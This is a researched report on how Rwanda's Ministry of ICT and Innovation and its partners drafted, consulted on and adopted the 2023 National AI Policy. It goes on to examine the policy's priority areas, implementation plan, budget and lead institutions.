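# How Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation Drafted and Adopted the 2023 National AI Policy

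## The institutions involved and the first work on an AI policy

Rwanda's National AI Policy is a government plan to spread the use of artificial intelligence (AI) while limiting its risks. Cabinet approved it in April 2023, according to the International Science Council (2026), a federation of scientific bodies. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) developed it with support from the German aid programme FAIR Forward, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali (C4IR Rwanda), and the nonprofit The Future Society.

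MINICT published that list of credits in *The National AI Policy* (2023), and it appears word for word on the ministry's web page *Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD also names MINICT and RURA as the developers in its database entry on *The National AI Policy* (2025). But a "national contact point" added that entry before an OECD analyst updated it, so the three records probably come from the same source.

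### The ministry, the regulator and the force of a Cabinet policy

MINICT describes its role on its *Mandate* page as writing Rwanda's policies on information technology and innovation and monitoring how the rest of government carries them out. An AI policy fell within that role. Paula Ingabire, the minister who launched it, had earlier headed the ICT business development department at the Rwanda Development Board, the state's investment agency, and coordinated the Kigali Innovation City project, according to her biography on the ministry's *About The Ministry* page.

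RURA is a less obvious co-developer. A 2001 law, replaced in 2013, created it to regulate telecommunications, electricity, water, waste removal, gas and transport. Its remit now ranges from postal services to radiation protection. RURA does not list AI among its sectors, but it does list information technology and the internet, which is most likely why it was involved. It has its own legal personality and controls its own finances. It reports to the Office of the Prime Minister and coordinates with the ministry in charge of each sector, which for digital technology is MINICT. RURA also wrote the ethics guidelines that accompany the policy.

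In Rwanda, a Cabinet "policy" states what the government plans to do and binds no company or private person, so the AI policy is not regulation, even though a regulator was involved. Article 95 of the constitution, as revised in 2015 and in force when Cabinet approved the AI policy, does not include policies in its ranking of legal norms. The ranking lists the constitution first, followed by organic laws (statutes on key matters that the constitution reserves for them), ratified treaties, ordinary laws, and orders.

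Laws and national policies also have different adoption procedures. Under the English text of the constitution in Constitute's *Rwanda 2003 (rev. 2015)* (2015), a deputy or the Cabinet can initiate an ordinary law, but it needs an absolute majority of the members of parliament present to pass, and the president then promulgates it. A national policy needs only agreement between the president and the Cabinet meeting, and Article 117 makes Cabinet responsible for implementing it. The prime minister must communicate Cabinet decisions to the leadership of both chambers within eight days, but the constitution does not require parliament to vote on them.

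On 26 April 2017, Cabinet approved the Data Revolution Policy and the National Digital Talent Policy, two forerunners of the AI policy. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Statement on Cabinet Decisions of 26/04/2017* (2017) lists the two policies, draft laws and orders under three separate headings. Unlike the draft laws, the two policies did not have to go to parliament.

Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, wrote in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), an opinion piece first published in the Kigali newspaper The New Times, that the policy's ethical principles are policy commitments and not statutory duties, so a company that deploys a robot in Rwanda has no enforceable obligation specific to AI. A policy can still affect private firms considerably through the budgets, procurement and later rules that follow from it. After Victor Muvunyi,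 a senior technologist at MINICT, discussed the AI policy with The New Times in June 2024, the newspaper reported that the policy laid the basis for specific regulations and guidelines.

### The three supporting bodies

"FAIR Forward – Artificial Intelligence for All" began in 2019 as a project of GIZ, the German government's agency for international development cooperation. Germany's development ministry, BMZ, provides its funding and mandate, with further support through the federal government's AI strategy, according to BMZ's *Artificial intelligence for development cooperation*. Balthas Seibold, one of the project's two leads, explained in Devex's *Inside Germany's drive to democratize AI* that the ministry had decided to connect its existing digital development work with the national AI strategy that Germany was then starting to implement. Rwanda was among the first five partner countries,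 with Uganda, Ghana, South Africa and India, and Kenya and Indonesia have since joined.

GIZ's *Key actions of FAIR Forward with links to key information* (2026) groups FAIR Forward's global work under three headings: access to training data and open-source AI, local technical skills, and policy frameworks for responsible AI. Support for Rwanda's policy falls under the third. Germany also had its own interest in the project, which BMZ describes as a way of implementing the German AI strategy internationally.

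C4IR Rwanda is closer to the government. At the World Economic Forum's 2020 annual meeting in Davos, Rwanda signed an agreement with the Forum to set up the centre, according to the OECD's entry on the *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)* (2025), which lists MINICT as the responsible organisation. The Forum had launched a network of such centres in 2017 to promote the responsible adoption of new technologies, and UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) describes Rwanda's as the first African member. The government chose data governance and AI as the centre's subjects.

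Crystal Rugege, the centre's managing director, described its beginnings in Brookings' *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa* (2024), a podcast interview. She said the partnership between the government and the Forum was "loosely defined", partly so that each centre could follow national priorities. For its first three years, the Kigali centre concentrated on the laws, policies and governance frameworks that Rwanda would need for AI and other technologies that depend on data. The centre had a public mandate to help write such policies, so its account of the AI policy is therefore a participant's. Rugege named the Gates Foundation as the supporter of one later health project but did not discuss the centre's core funding.

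The Future Society is an American nonprofit that combines policy research with advisory work for governments and other organisations. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 and first incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe* profile. It organised a forum on AI governance at the World Government Summit in 2018 and 2019, according to its own *The Future Society* listing on Idealist. Of the three supporters, it was the specialist in AI governance, and it had neither a German development mandate nor a formal tie to the Rwandan state.

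### Why the government wanted a policy

The AI policy is one of a long series of Rwandan plans that treat digital technology as a route out of poverty. Vision 2050, the longest-term of these plans, sets targets for Rwanda to become an upper-middle-income country by 2035 and a high-income one by 2050, which MINICT repeated in *Rwanda's National Broadband Policy and Strategy* (2022). The Smart Rwanda Master Plan turned the general ambition into a programme for information technology. MINICT's *ICT for Governance Cluster Strategy 2020-2024* describes the plans' common aim as moving the country from an agrarian economy to a competitive, knowledge-based one. The opening pages of the AI policy name both Vision 2050 and the master plan as its foundations.

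By January 2019 the government also had an ICT Hub Strategy to make Rwanda the leading technology hub in Africa. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Rwanda's ICT Hub Strategy* (2019), the country was doing well on three of the six prerequisites for such a hub but had gaps in skilled workers, innovation and advanced technological capability. An AI policy would have to address much the same gaps, and the 2023 document puts skills first among its priority areas.

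Rwanda also wanted to attract companies. It is small and landlocked, and it had been presenting itself as a "proof-of-concept" country, where a firm could build and test a product before taking it to larger markets. *AI eyed to transform health care in Rwanda* (2019), a chapter in the annual compilation Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), gives two examples. Zipline, a Californian company, was delivering blood and medicines by drone and setting up its second launch site. Babyl, a London-based health care provider, had two million registered users in Rwanda and had finished a pilot of an AI chatbot that sorted patients by the urgency of their symptoms. A health official quoted in the chapter said the country had one doctor for more than 10,000 people, which helps explain why the government welcomed both companies.

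The first of the AI policy's five national objectives, to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion", applies this approach to AI. The two roles are in tension, because a country that invites companies to test new products has reason to keep its rules light, but those early tests may involve the people least able to judge the risks.

### The first reported work, in 2019

The GISWatch chapter also contains the earliest report of work on the AI policy. It draws on a May 2019 interview with Antoine Sebera, the government's chief innovation officer. AI was in the news in Kigali, where the humanoid robot Sophia had appeared at the Transform Africa Summit that month. Sebera described AI as a global trend that raised ethical, social and cultural issues, and he thought Rwanda needed policies that would help the economy grow while protecting people.

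According to the chapter, MINICT was already supervising policy development. Its partners were the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA, which runs much of the government's digital work), RURA, and "all relevant stakeholders" from the public and private sectors and civil society. MINICT and RURA, the two bodies credited as developers in 2023, were therefore involved four years earlier. RISA was not credited, although the policy's implementation plan makes it the lead institution for many of the activities on computing infrastructure.

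It is harder to tell how far the work had gone. The chapter mentions no draft, timetable or named team, and it recommends that Rwanda put in place policy frameworks to determine how AI should be governed. This suggests that the work was at an early stage, perhaps little more than a decision to begin. Kimumwe, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, dates Rwanda's adoption of a national AI policy to 2019, but the policy was still in development that May, and Cabinet approved it in 2023. The start of the work may have been mistaken for its completion.

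In 2019, C4IR Rwanda did not yet exist and FAIR Forward was only just being launched. GISWatch's account from that year mentions neither FAIR Forward nor The Future Society in connection with the work on the policy. On this evidence, the government started the policy, and the outside organisations joined a project that MINICT had already taken up.

### The data protection law, and why AI got a policy instead

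While the AI policy was at this early stage, the government was also preparing a personal data law. According to Rugege, drafting began in mid-2019, after Rwanda ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection. Sebera told GISWatch that Rwanda had looked to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and that a data protection policy would be in place by 2020, but the work took longer than Sebera expected.

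When C4IR Rwanda opened in 2020, one of the minister's first requests was that it review the draft law. According to Rugege, the centre found that the drafters had not fully considered how the law would affect different groups. It consulted groups including banks, telecoms companies, very small businesses, and cloud providers based abroad. The GDPR was a poor fit in places because Rwanda's economy and society are organised so differently. It was unclear whether a tiny firm could afford to comply, or what consent means when part of the population cannot use digital services without help. Rugege said the aim was a law that would protect citizens and still leave room for innovation. This account of the centre's influence comes from the centre itself, without details of which clauses changed as a result.

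The law passed in October 2021 as Law No 058/2021. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, outlines the law's main terms in its *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026). The law covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in Rwanda, including organisations established elsewhere. They must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and register with the National Cyber Security Authority, which enforces the law. They also need the authority's permission to store personal data outside the country. The law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based on automated processing, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*.

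Rwandan law therefore covered a good deal of AI before the AI policy existed. A company would have to comply if it trained a model on patients' records or stored those records on a foreign server. The law would largely not apply to systems that use no personal data. Existing organisations had until 15 October 2023 to comply, so the country's main legal check on AI was still in its transition period when Cabinet approved the AI policy in April 2023.

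The government took what Rugege called "a slightly different approach" to AI itself. She said that few people and organisations in Rwanda were using it, and that "strong governance instruments are not really appropriate" in that situation because nobody knew enough about how AI would affect the country. The government preferred a policy and strategy that would encourage innovation, with guardrails to keep AI safe and inclusive.

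This argument makes sense, because rules written before a technology is in use are mostly guesses about which harms will matter, and the consultations on the data law had shown how badly an imported model can fit. But it depends on low adoption meaning low exposure, and Rwanda's efforts to attract companies like Babyl weaken that link, since one successful pilot in a national health system can quickly reach many people. Mugisha made a related objection in the 2026 opinion piece, that a country needs laws for a technology once someone deploys it there, wherever it was built. Rwanda already imports cars with self-driving hardware that nobody has certified for local use.

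Rugege gave this explanation in October 2024, eighteen months after Cabinet's decision, as the head of an organisation that had helped with the policy. Her account fits what the government did, but it is not a record of the deliberations. Neither the Sebera interview nor the published policy mentions ministers considering and rejecting a binding AI law in 2019 or afterwards. Rwanda still had no dedicated AI statute when CIPIT reviewed its laws in July 2026.

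## How the policy was drafted and who was consulted

MINICT officially requested a national AI policy in the first quarter of 2020, some months after Antoine Sebera had described the early work to GISWatch. *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the three years between that request and Cabinet's approval. It is an insiders' account, since GIZ published it with a network of African and Asian officials who work on AI policy, and all but one of its authors belonged to FAIR Forward. The playbook's two Rwandan interviewees were Esther Kunda of MINICT and Joris Cyizere of C4IR Rwanda. Its list of interviewees includes nobody from RURA or The Future Society.

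On the most consistent reading of the authors' timeline, drafting began in July 2020, consultation ran from September 2020 to June 2021, and a draft existed by July 2021. Officials reviewed it in validation workshops between June and September 2022, and the text was final that October, six months before Cabinet approved it. Some of these years are inferred, but they fit the authors' general advice to allow at least 12 months for drafting and another six for approval.

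### The engagement of The Future Society

The drafting was already under way when the Rwanda Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy, took place at GIZ's Digi Center in Kigali on 30 September 2020, with 473 participants online. According to the forum's report, *Internet for ICT and Innovation in the time of COVID-19* (2020), MINICT and RURA, supported by GIZ, had engaged The Future Society to develop a national AI strategy. The AI policy came up separately from the forum's three panels, in an item the report attributes to unnamed "leading actors" of the policy.

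Five weeks later, on 3 November, the work had its own session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. The programme entry, *National AI Strategies & AI for Sustainable Development* (2020), lists three presenters for the Rwandan project: Kim Schulte of FAIR Forward, and Yolanda Lannquist and Philip Gasaatura of The Future Society. It lists no one from MINICT or RURA.

The entry describes the project as "our work", so it is The Future Society's own account, written when most of the work was still to be done. Parts of it match the Kigali report almost word for word, and the two probably share a source. The important difference is that the Kigali report says the government engaged The Future Society "to develop" the strategy, while the November entry says "to support the development" of it. The November wording is closer to the credit line that MINICT later published, but neither version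 establishes who wrote the text.

The November entry describes the engagement as one by MINICT and RURA "with implementation by GIZ FAIR Forward", which most likely means that GIZ handled the contract and paid for it. Neither forum's record includes the contract value, the terms of reference or the partners' reasons for choosing The Future Society.

The November entry lists three products: a national AI policy, AI ethics guidelines, and a practical implementation strategy suited to Rwanda. The Future Society argued for such a package because developing countries have "more to gain, more to lose" from AI than others do. Its experience was mainly in comparing countries' AI strategies, which it had done with the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership. It was only then launching a programme to advise governments, mainly in the Global South, on their own strategies, so Rwanda was an early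 client.

### The diagnostic assessment

The drafting team's first substantial task was to assess Rwanda's starting position. The team reviewed existing digital policies, mapped the organisations with a stake in AI, and read other countries' AI policies for ideas and blind spots. It then combined the findings from workshops and interviews into an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. According to Anthony and colleagues, this work covered skills, data, digital infrastructure, governance, and how companies and public bodies were already using AI.

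The result was the "Diagnostic Assessment of Rwanda's AI Ecosystem". In its published summary of the policy, the Ministry of ICT and Innovation calls the assessment the "foundational knowledge base" for the recommendations. The assessment identified what was helping or holding back the use of AI, then the areas where government action could make a difference. The policy groups its recommendations under six such areas.

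The summary does not reproduce the assessment, but it shows the link to the recommendations by listing problems beside them. Start-ups had trouble getting enough computing power to train models, so the policy proposes ways for them to use international cloud services. Little data was digital, and most of what public bodies and companies held was inaccessible, so the policy calls for a task force to write rules for sharing it. Few ministries were using AI, so the policy also proposes pilots and training.

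These problems and their remedies are plausible, and none is specific to Rwanda. The summary does not show how severe each problem was, what evidence the team had for it, or which weaknesses the team found but chose not to address. The assessment also drew on the same workshops and interviews as the rest of the consultation, so it is not a separate check on what participants told the drafters.

### Who took part in the consultation

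The ministry's summary gives the size of the consultation as "over 120 participants in 8 workshops, 8 stakeholder surveys", plus interviews. Anthony and colleagues break the totals down:

- Two workshops brought together participants from different kinds of organisation, across six sectors.
- Six were validation workshops with the public sector.
- The eight surveys went to people who had attended workshops, and asked about the ethics guidelines and implementation.
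- The interviews were with more than 35 "key AI actors" from Rwanda. The team also consulted experts at the OECD and the World Economic Forum.

The consultation looks narrower in the breakdown than in the totals. Three-quarters of the workshops were for public bodies, and the surveys went back to people who were already in the process. It is unclear whether the 120 participants include the interviewees. If they do, the workshops reached only about 85 people.

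If the validation workshops took place in mid-2022, the ministries were responding to a draft about a year old, and only the two mixed workshops could have helped shape it from the start. It made sense to spend so much time with ministries because they would have to carry out much of the policy, and Anthony and colleagues argue that officials are more likely to do so when drafters involve them early. But a meeting held to validate a draft gives participants little opportunity to question its premises.

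Many of the officials were also new to AI. Policymakers from ministries including agriculture, health, transport and education took a week-long crash course on AI, its uses and the policy questions it raises. The course probably made their comments more useful, although a week is not long to prepare for judging a national plan. Before the drafting began, the government had created the post of chief digital officer in each ministry, which gave the drafting team a contact there.

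Civil society rarely appears in these accounts. Sebera's 2019 description of the project included it among the stakeholders. Anthony and colleagues list ministries, the private sector and academia for Rwanda, although their general advice is to include civil society and marginalised groups. Civil society organisations may have attended the two mixed workshops or given interviews, but neither the playbook nor the ministry's summary has a participant list that would confirm this.

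The two documents also do not give dates for individual workshops or record objections and the drafters' replies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the totals whether a bank, a farmers' group or a hospital asked for something and got it, or whether anyone opposed the plan. Rugege's account of the data protection consultations is partial, but it does mention what worried particular groups.

Other governments in the same network left a fuller public record of consultation. The Indian state of Telangana posted the final draft of its AI procurement guidelines on a government website for a month and invited comments. Kenya published its draft AI strategy for public validation in January 2025. Anthony and colleagues' timeline for Rwanda includes no comparable step.

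*Informed approach to the design and formulation of Artificial Intelligence National Strategy*, a desk study by Karanja for the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, scored five African AI strategies on five indicators. Rwanda's policy averaged 74%, with 72% for its multi-stakeholder approach, 68% for data protection and ethics, 80% each for human capital and for investment in core industries, and 70% for regional and international collaboration. These scores do not measure how the policy was drafted or who was consulted.

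Karanja based the 72% on what the policy promises to do, such as holding an annual forum on the ethics guidelines and a dialogue with universities about cloud computing skills, not on how it was drafted. For Nigeria's strategy, which scored 65%, Karanja considered how it came about, including a workshop where local and international experts wrote it together, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The indicators also come partly from a framework by the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the network to which C4IR Rwanda belongs. A policy that people close to that network helped to write might be expected to score well on them.

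### The flagship sectors and the economic case

The policy names five flagship sectors: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transportation, and agriculture. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation says the consultation identified these as sectors where adopting AI could bring high rewards. For each sector, the policy describes how far AI use had come, the main organisations, the opportunities and challenges, and the next steps.

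The participants' surviving suggestions include using AI in tax administration, agriculture, health and banking. They thought weather data could help predict droughts and plan irrigation, diagnostic tools could predict infectious diseases, diabetes and cancer, and chatbots could make almost any organisation more efficient. Agriculture, health and banking became flagship sectors, but tax administration did not, perhaps because the policy deals with government services separately.

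In the interview with Brookings, Rugege gave another account of how the sectors were chosen. She said that C4IR Rwanda's main role in the policy was to assess AI's economic potential in the country and identify the sectors that would benefit most. The centre worked with the consulting firm McKinsey to develop more than 30 use cases in nine sectors. She said this made the policy "less theoretical" and more useful to public bodies deciding what to adopt and companies deciding where to invest.

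Both accounts can be true. Participants may have proposed sectors that the centre's analysis then supported, or the analysis may have set the options that participants discussed. But the mixed workshops covered six sectors, McKinsey and the centre covered nine, and the policy included five. Neither Rugege nor the ministry explains how the list became shorter, or what counted as a high reward.

Anthony and colleagues support part of Rugege's account. They report that an internal study by C4IR Rwanda of AI's potential economic impact gave the drafters a clearer idea of the technology's value in different sectors. This may well be the McKinsey work, although they do not mention the firm. They present the study as an example of how to win over senior officials, who find a concrete benefit to their own sector more persuasive than a general case for AI. The study therefore served as advocacy as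 well as analysis, and outsiders cannot check it because it is internal.

Rugege gave no dates for the work she said the centre had done with McKinsey to inform the policy. The policy's implementation plan lists a future market study to forecast AI's economic impact in Rwanda and the applications that could drive it, which is very similar to the work she described. The McKinsey work may have been a first pass, with a fuller forecast to follow, or some of what Rugege described in 2024 may have come after the drafting.

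It is also unclear whether the centre's work produced the estimate that AI could be worth $589 million to Rwanda's economy. This is plausible, since the subject fits and a study of 30 use cases might naturally add up their value. But Rugege gave no total when she described the work with McKinsey. Anthony and colleagues give none for the internal study, and the ministry's summary contains no such estimate.

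### The ethics guidelines

The ethics guidelines were the second of the three planned products. The ministry's summary attributes them to RURA and describes them as covering risks from an AI system's development through its use. Victor Muvunyi of MINICT explained some of the principles to The New Times. Beneficence and non-maleficence mean that a system should do good and avoid harm. Autonomy means that people stay in control and that a system should not manipulate them.

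RURA probably did not write the guidelines alone. They were part of the package that The Future Society presented in November 2020, and the surveys of workshop participants included questions about them. Anthony and colleagues describe RURA's task as a policy analysis of guidelines that already existed in draft, and they list C4IR Rwanda as jointly responsible for them. Most likely, the supporting organisations helped to prepare a text, and RURA reviewed it and took ownership of it. A regulator's name would give voluntary principles more weight with the companies it supervises.

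The status of the guidelines is also unclear. The ministry's summary includes them among the policy's highlights as a published document, but Anthony and colleagues still listed them as "forthcoming" in February 2025, almost two years after Cabinet's decision. This may be because a text was circulating that RURA had not yet formally issued.

### From the first draft to Cabinet

The Future Society's engagement covered 2020 and 2021, so it may have ended around the time the first draft was ready. The next stage is the least documented part of the process. The timeline has no entry between the July 2021 draft and the validation workshops that began in June 2022.

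During those months, Parliament passed the data protection law, and in late 2021 FAIR Forward ran an online training programme for officials from its partner countries who worked on digital, data and AI policy. The programme led to the launch of the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network in Cape Town in March 2022, with Rwanda among the six founding countries. These exchanges may have influenced the Rwandan draft, but Anthony and colleagues do not describe any resulting changes.

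They attribute the policy's survival to a small group inside MINICT and C4IR Rwanda that kept working on it until Cabinet approved it. Without that group, they write, the draft "might have gathered dust". This was a real risk, since in February 2025 they listed another MINICT document, the 2020 Emerging Technologies Strategy and Action Plan, as not yet adopted, although it was meant to guide the country's choice of technologies until 2025. However, their interviewees came from the two organisations they credit.

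Anthony and colleagues also do not report what happened in the six months between the final text and Cabinet's decision, including which ministries commented, whether the finance ministry questioned the costs, or whether the text changed again. The published summary contains only the final version, so readers cannot use it to compare the 2021 draft with the approved policy.

### Who receives the credit

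Later accounts differ on who made the policy. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* describes C4IR Rwanda, "the Forum's Centre", as a key contributor that worked with MINICT and GIZ. CIO Africa's *Rwanda Launches AI Policy To Drive Economic Growth* credits MINICT, GIZ, the wider technology sector and a "Center of AI Policy and Innovation of Rwanda", which may be C4IR Rwanda under another name. An opinion piece from University College Dublin lists MINICT, The Future Society and FAIR Forward, along with the Rwandan Space Agency, which none of the other accounts mentions.

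| Account | MINICT | RURA | C4IR Rwanda | GIZ or FAIR Forward | The Future Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation | Developer | Developer | Supporter | Supporter | Supporter |
| Anthony and colleagues | Leader | Leader | Leader | Supporter | Supporter |
| Internet Governance Forum | Client | Client | Not named | Implementer | Engaged to support |
| World Economic Forum | Partner | Not named | Key contributor | Partner | Not named |
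| CIO Africa | Developer | Not named | Possibly, under another name | Developer | Not named |
| University College Dublin | Consulted | Not named | Not named | Consulted | Consulted |

Only MINICT and GIZ, the latter sometimes through FAIR Forward, appear in every account. RURA, officially a co-developer, is missing from the three later accounts, perhaps because it did not publicize its role and few people would look to a utilities regulator for AI policy. Anthony and colleagues explain that the leaders shared the work so that it would cover both strategy and regulation, which gives RURA a clearer purpose than the official credit does.

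The sources disagree most about the role of C4IR Rwanda. The 2020 descriptions of the project do not mention it, the official credits list it as a supporter, and the playbook describes it as a leader. Its role probably grew, since the centre was new when The Future Society began work and was still there to help take the draft to Cabinet after the consultants' engagement had ended. The World Economic Forum also has a reason to emphasise the centre, because it helped to found it.

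McKinsey appears in none of these lists. Its part in the policy rests on Rugege's interview alone.

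## What Cabinet approved and how it was to be carried out

### The date of approval

Cabinet most likely approved the National AI Policy on Thursday, 20 April 2023. That date comes from *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, an alert by the technology policy consultancy Access Partnership. The Government of Rwanda's weekly digest, *Rwanda in the News* (2023), confirms that Cabinet met that day, but its item on the meeting is about tax reforms and does not mention AI.

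This omission is weak evidence, since the digest reports only one subject from the meeting and links to the resolutions for the rest. The Cabinet communiqué would settle the question, but it is not on the *Cabinet decisions* page of Rwanda's Office of the Prime Minister, where the entries are from March and April 2026. Access Partnership also makes at least one mistake, calling Rwanda the first African country to design such a policy. The OECD's 2026 case study *AI governance in Africa* dates Mauritius's strategy to 2018 and Egypt's to 2020. The month is better supported than the day. The New Times reported in May 2023 that Cabinet had "recently" approved the policy, and Nkurunziza (2026), in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*, also gives April 2023.

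Other records date the policy to 2022. Digital Watch labels its copy of *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2022) "April 2022". The OECD's case study and a statement by the Government of Rwanda (2026) to the International Labour Conference in June 2026 both give 2022 as the year of adoption. None of these sources explains the date.

The policy's own timetable starts in fiscal year 2023/24, which fits 2023 better. The OECD's table has other inconsistencies, such as listing Lesotho as both having adopted a strategy and still developing one. The New Times reported the decision within weeks, so its account should count for more than labels and summaries from years later.

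### The six priority areas

The policy sorts its six priority areas by function. Skills, computing infrastructure and data are "enablers" because any use of AI depends on them. Adoption by government and adoption by companies are "accelerators", and the ethics guidelines are the only "safeguard". An implementation plan divides the 14 recommendations in these areas into activities.

| Priority area | Group | Main commitments | Activities |
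|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | A national skills programme with apprenticeships; funding for master's degrees and PhDs; AI in school curricula; visas for skilled foreigners | 21 |
| Infrastructure and computing | Enabler | Affordable cloud services for companies and researchers; plans for a data centre to serve the continent | 18 |
| Data | Enabler | Rules for sharing data; public data sets that AI developers can use | 7 |
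| Public sector | Accelerator | Training for regulators; an annual AI readiness index; procurement open to local AI firms; a fund to share the risk of research projects | 10 |
| Private sector | Accelerator | Five national AI projects; co-investment in start-ups; a Presidential Council on AI | 12 |
| Ethics guidelines | Safeguard | Promotion and regular revision of the guidelines; AI ethics officers in government; membership of international bodies | 7 |

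The plan numbers its activities 1 to 73 but uses 49 and 50 twice, so there are 75. Skills account for 28% of them, the largest share, and training also appears in other areas, for example in courses for procurement staff.

The activities with the most legal force are under infrastructure, where the National Cyber Security Authority is to register cloud providers, audit them and enforce the data protection law. The work under the ethics guidelines is mostly promotion, consultation and revision, except for a set of "regulatory sandbox" projects in which developers could test new AI systems under controlled conditions.

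Some of the commitments are also smaller than they appear. Recommendation 6 would make Rwanda a cloud computing host for the whole continent, but the plan's indicator of success is "a blueprint" for a large data centre. The activities are a feasibility study, an economic analysis, a study of skills gaps, the allocation of land, a roadmap and better internet connections, but not construction of the data centre. This caution makes sense for such an expensive project, but it means that Rwanda could meet the indicator without adding any computing capacity.

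Recommendation 11 describes a Presidential Council on AI, made up of academic and industry leaders, that would advise government and companies and raise AI's profile nationally. The published plan lists no activities for the council and does not assign any institution to set it up.

### How the implementation plan works

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation published the plan as a summary, which refers readers to the full policy document for details. Each priority area has one or more "outputs", the results the government wants. Each output has at least one indicator and a table of activities, with columns for the lead institution and for each fiscal year from 2023/24 to 2027/28.

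The proposed investment fund for AI start-ups shows how the plan turns a recommendation into activities. In Recommendation 12, the government says that start-ups struggle to get financing and promises to build on its existing Seed Investment Fund to invest alongside specialist funds. The plan lists this under an output about a strong ecosystem for AI start-ups, measured by the value of AI-related venture capital investments. C4IR Rwanda leads activity 62, a feasibility study for the fund, and MINICT leads activity 63, which is to establish it.

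This makes it clear whom to ask if the fund is never set up. The indicator is less useful, because six activities share it and venture capital also depends on factors outside Rwanda's control. If investment rose, the indicator would not show whether the fund, an incubator programme or a change in investor confidence was responsible. The summary also gives no starting figure or target for this or any other indicator.

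Other parts of the plan look less carefully assembled. The activity that sets up the public sector's risk-sharing fund comes before the feasibility study. Four activities for primary and secondary schools, including teacher training and technology labs, have the same output and indicators as the university programme. Taken literally, the plan would have the government judge its work in schools partly by the number of citations in AI papers. The duplication is probably a copying error in the summary.

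One indicator counts Rwandan-trained AI professionals who work elsewhere, either remotely or by moving abroad, as "skills export". The policy treats this as a benefit of exchange with other countries. The OECD's case study, based on a workshop with officials from 12 African countries, lists the loss of skilled people among the obstacles to governing AI. Remote workers may bring income into Rwanda, but the indicator combines them with people who leave, so a higher number could be good or bad for the country.

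At least a dozen of the 75 activities are studies, surveys or analyses. That is reasonable for a government only starting to use AI, but it meant many of the plan's early results would have been documents.

### The lead institutions

MINICT leads or shares the lead on 29 activities, more than any other body. C4IR Rwanda comes next, with 19, which is a large share for a supporting organisation. They include:

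- six of the seven data activities, such as setting up the task force on data sharing and studying whether Rwanda needs a shared data platform;
- the annual AI readiness index;
- work with MINICT on procurement guidelines, hackathons and the risk-sharing fund for government;
- nine of the 12 private-sector activities, including the market study, the five national AI projects and a programme that brings together industry and researchers.

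RURA, officially the policy's co-developer, is responsible for only seven tasks. It must improve the quality of Rwanda's internet connections and run the regulatory sandbox projects. With MINICT, it must also promote the ethics guidelines, bring regulators together to discuss versions of them for particular sectors, hold an annual consultation, revise the guidelines every three years, and apply to join international bodies on AI governance. Most of this is regulatory work, but none of it requires RURA to inspect AI systems or penalise the companies that make them.

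Rwandan institutions would have to carry out the plan, and they would need money to do so. GIZ and The Future Society do not lead any part of it.

### The budget

The New Times reported in May 2023 that the policy would need $76.5 million over five years, and that at least $1.2 million of this, or about 1.6%, was "already funded or budgeted". That left up to $75.3 million to find. The average for the 75 activities is about $1 million each, but the real costs must vary widely, since a workshop costs far less than land for data centres.

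The government approved the plan with little of its cost covered. This is not unusual for a five-year plan, because governments normally budget a year or a few years at a time, and the policy's first fiscal year had not begun when the newspaper published the figure. The published summary leaves out the budget, so it does not show which activities had money or how much the government expected from donors and companies.

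The AI policy was also in some tension with the tax reforms before Cabinet that day, which were meant to increase revenue by 1% of GDP by fiscal year 2025/26, according to the government's digest. The policy proposes tax relief for employers who retrain their staff and tax breaks for cloud computing projects. These concessions could be small enough to fit within the reforms, but the government would have to weigh them against its commitment to collect more.

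The $589 million estimate of AI's potential value, which The New Times attributed to the government, covers the same five years. It is almost eight times the planned spending, but it is for the whole AI ecosystem, and some of that growth might happen without the policy.

More money came later through the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme under MINICT that develops AI applications for health, education and agriculture. By June 2026 it had about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners such as the Gates Foundation, according to The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*. Njoya (2026), in *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation*, converts this to $17 million.

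The sum equals about 22% of the policy's original $76.5 million cost, but neither account says whether it counts towards that total, and the hub does not appear in the 2023 plan. The hub's projects include forecasting for medical supply chains, AI-assisted diagnostics for maternal health and learning assessments for schools. They serve the policy's general aim of wider AI adoption, but money for them does not necessarily pay for a skills assessment or a new school curriculum.

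### From the Responsible AI Office to a national agency

The policy recommended that MINICT set up a Responsible AI Office during the policy's first year to coordinate the implementation plan across the many institutions involved. The office would also promote responsible AI in government and business, represent Rwanda in international forums, handle communications, and monitor and evaluate the results.

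The office would also lead five activities itself: analysing tax incentives for training, running a programme of tax relief and grants for employers, organising AI meet-ups, holding networking events with professionals abroad, and recommending incentives for cloud computing. It is listed with another institution on two more. Tax relief is an odd task for a unit inside a technology ministry, which would presumably need the finance ministry's agreement. The plan relies on the office throughout but does not include creating it among the 75 activities.

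MINICT seems to have created something like the Responsible AI Office. In June 2024, close to the policy's one-year deadline, Victor Muvunyi told The New Times that the ministry had "established an AI office" to ensure that Rwanda implemented AI technologies responsibly and effectively. Muvunyi did not call it the Responsible AI Office, and the newspaper gave no opening date, staff numbers or budget. The New Times also described RISA as the body responsible for implementing the policy, which suggests that the division of work was unclear even to people following it closely.

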